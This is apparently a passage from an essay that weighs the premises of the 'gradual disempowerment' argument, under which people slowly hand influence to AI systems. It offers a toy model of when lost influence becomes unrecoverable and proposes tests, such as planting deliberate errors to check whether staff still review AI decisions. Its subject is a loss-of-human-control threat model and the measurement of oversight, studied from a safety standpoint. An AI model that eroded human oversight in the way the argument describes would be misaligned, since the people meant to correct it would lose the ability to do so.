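The fourth premise is more doubtful. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Customers can refuse to buy from firms that treat them badly, and courts can require a human decision. These corrections sometimes work well. The seizures from honest US shopkeepers, for example, led to a new policy within a few years and then to a new law. A defender of the argument could reply that the shopkeepers knew what they had lost and could blame a particular agency, whereas gradual disempowerment might have no obvious victim or culprit. Retired people also live in countries that still depend on other people's work. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and many of them are undemocratic, though Norway is a democracy.

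Whether people can reverse a gradual loss of influence depends largely on how early they react. In a crude illustration, people start with 100 points of influence and handovers to AI systems remove 3 a year. Once people notice, they can win back at most 5% of their remaining influence each year. At 80 points they regain 4 a year, more than they lose. Below 60 they regain less than 3, so their influence keeps falling. If nobody reacts for 14 years, influence drops to 58, which is too low to recover. Critics who trust markets, voters and institutions expect a reaction well before then. Kulveit and colleagues believe preventing the loss will take substantial effort, including international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

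Researchers could test the third premise now. Many organisations already record which decisions their staff leave to AI systems and how often staff change the results. If the rate of changes falls, the AI may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. Managers could find out which by inserting a few deliberate errors where the outcome doesn't matter and counting how many the staff catch. They should compare this count with the first year's as well as the previous year's.

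Part of the sixth premise is testable too. A hospital or tax office could switch off its AI systems for a day and see whether its staff can still do the work. If they can this year but can't in three years' time, the organisation's reliance on AI has become harder to reverse, regardless of its written plans.

The fourth premise is much harder to measure, because human influence has no agreed unit and Nayebi's control meter relies on risk scores that someone has to assign. Researchers could look for indirect evidence, such as whether governments that raise less of their revenue from taxes on wages listen less to voters. But countries differ in many other ways, and the effect might take decades to appear.
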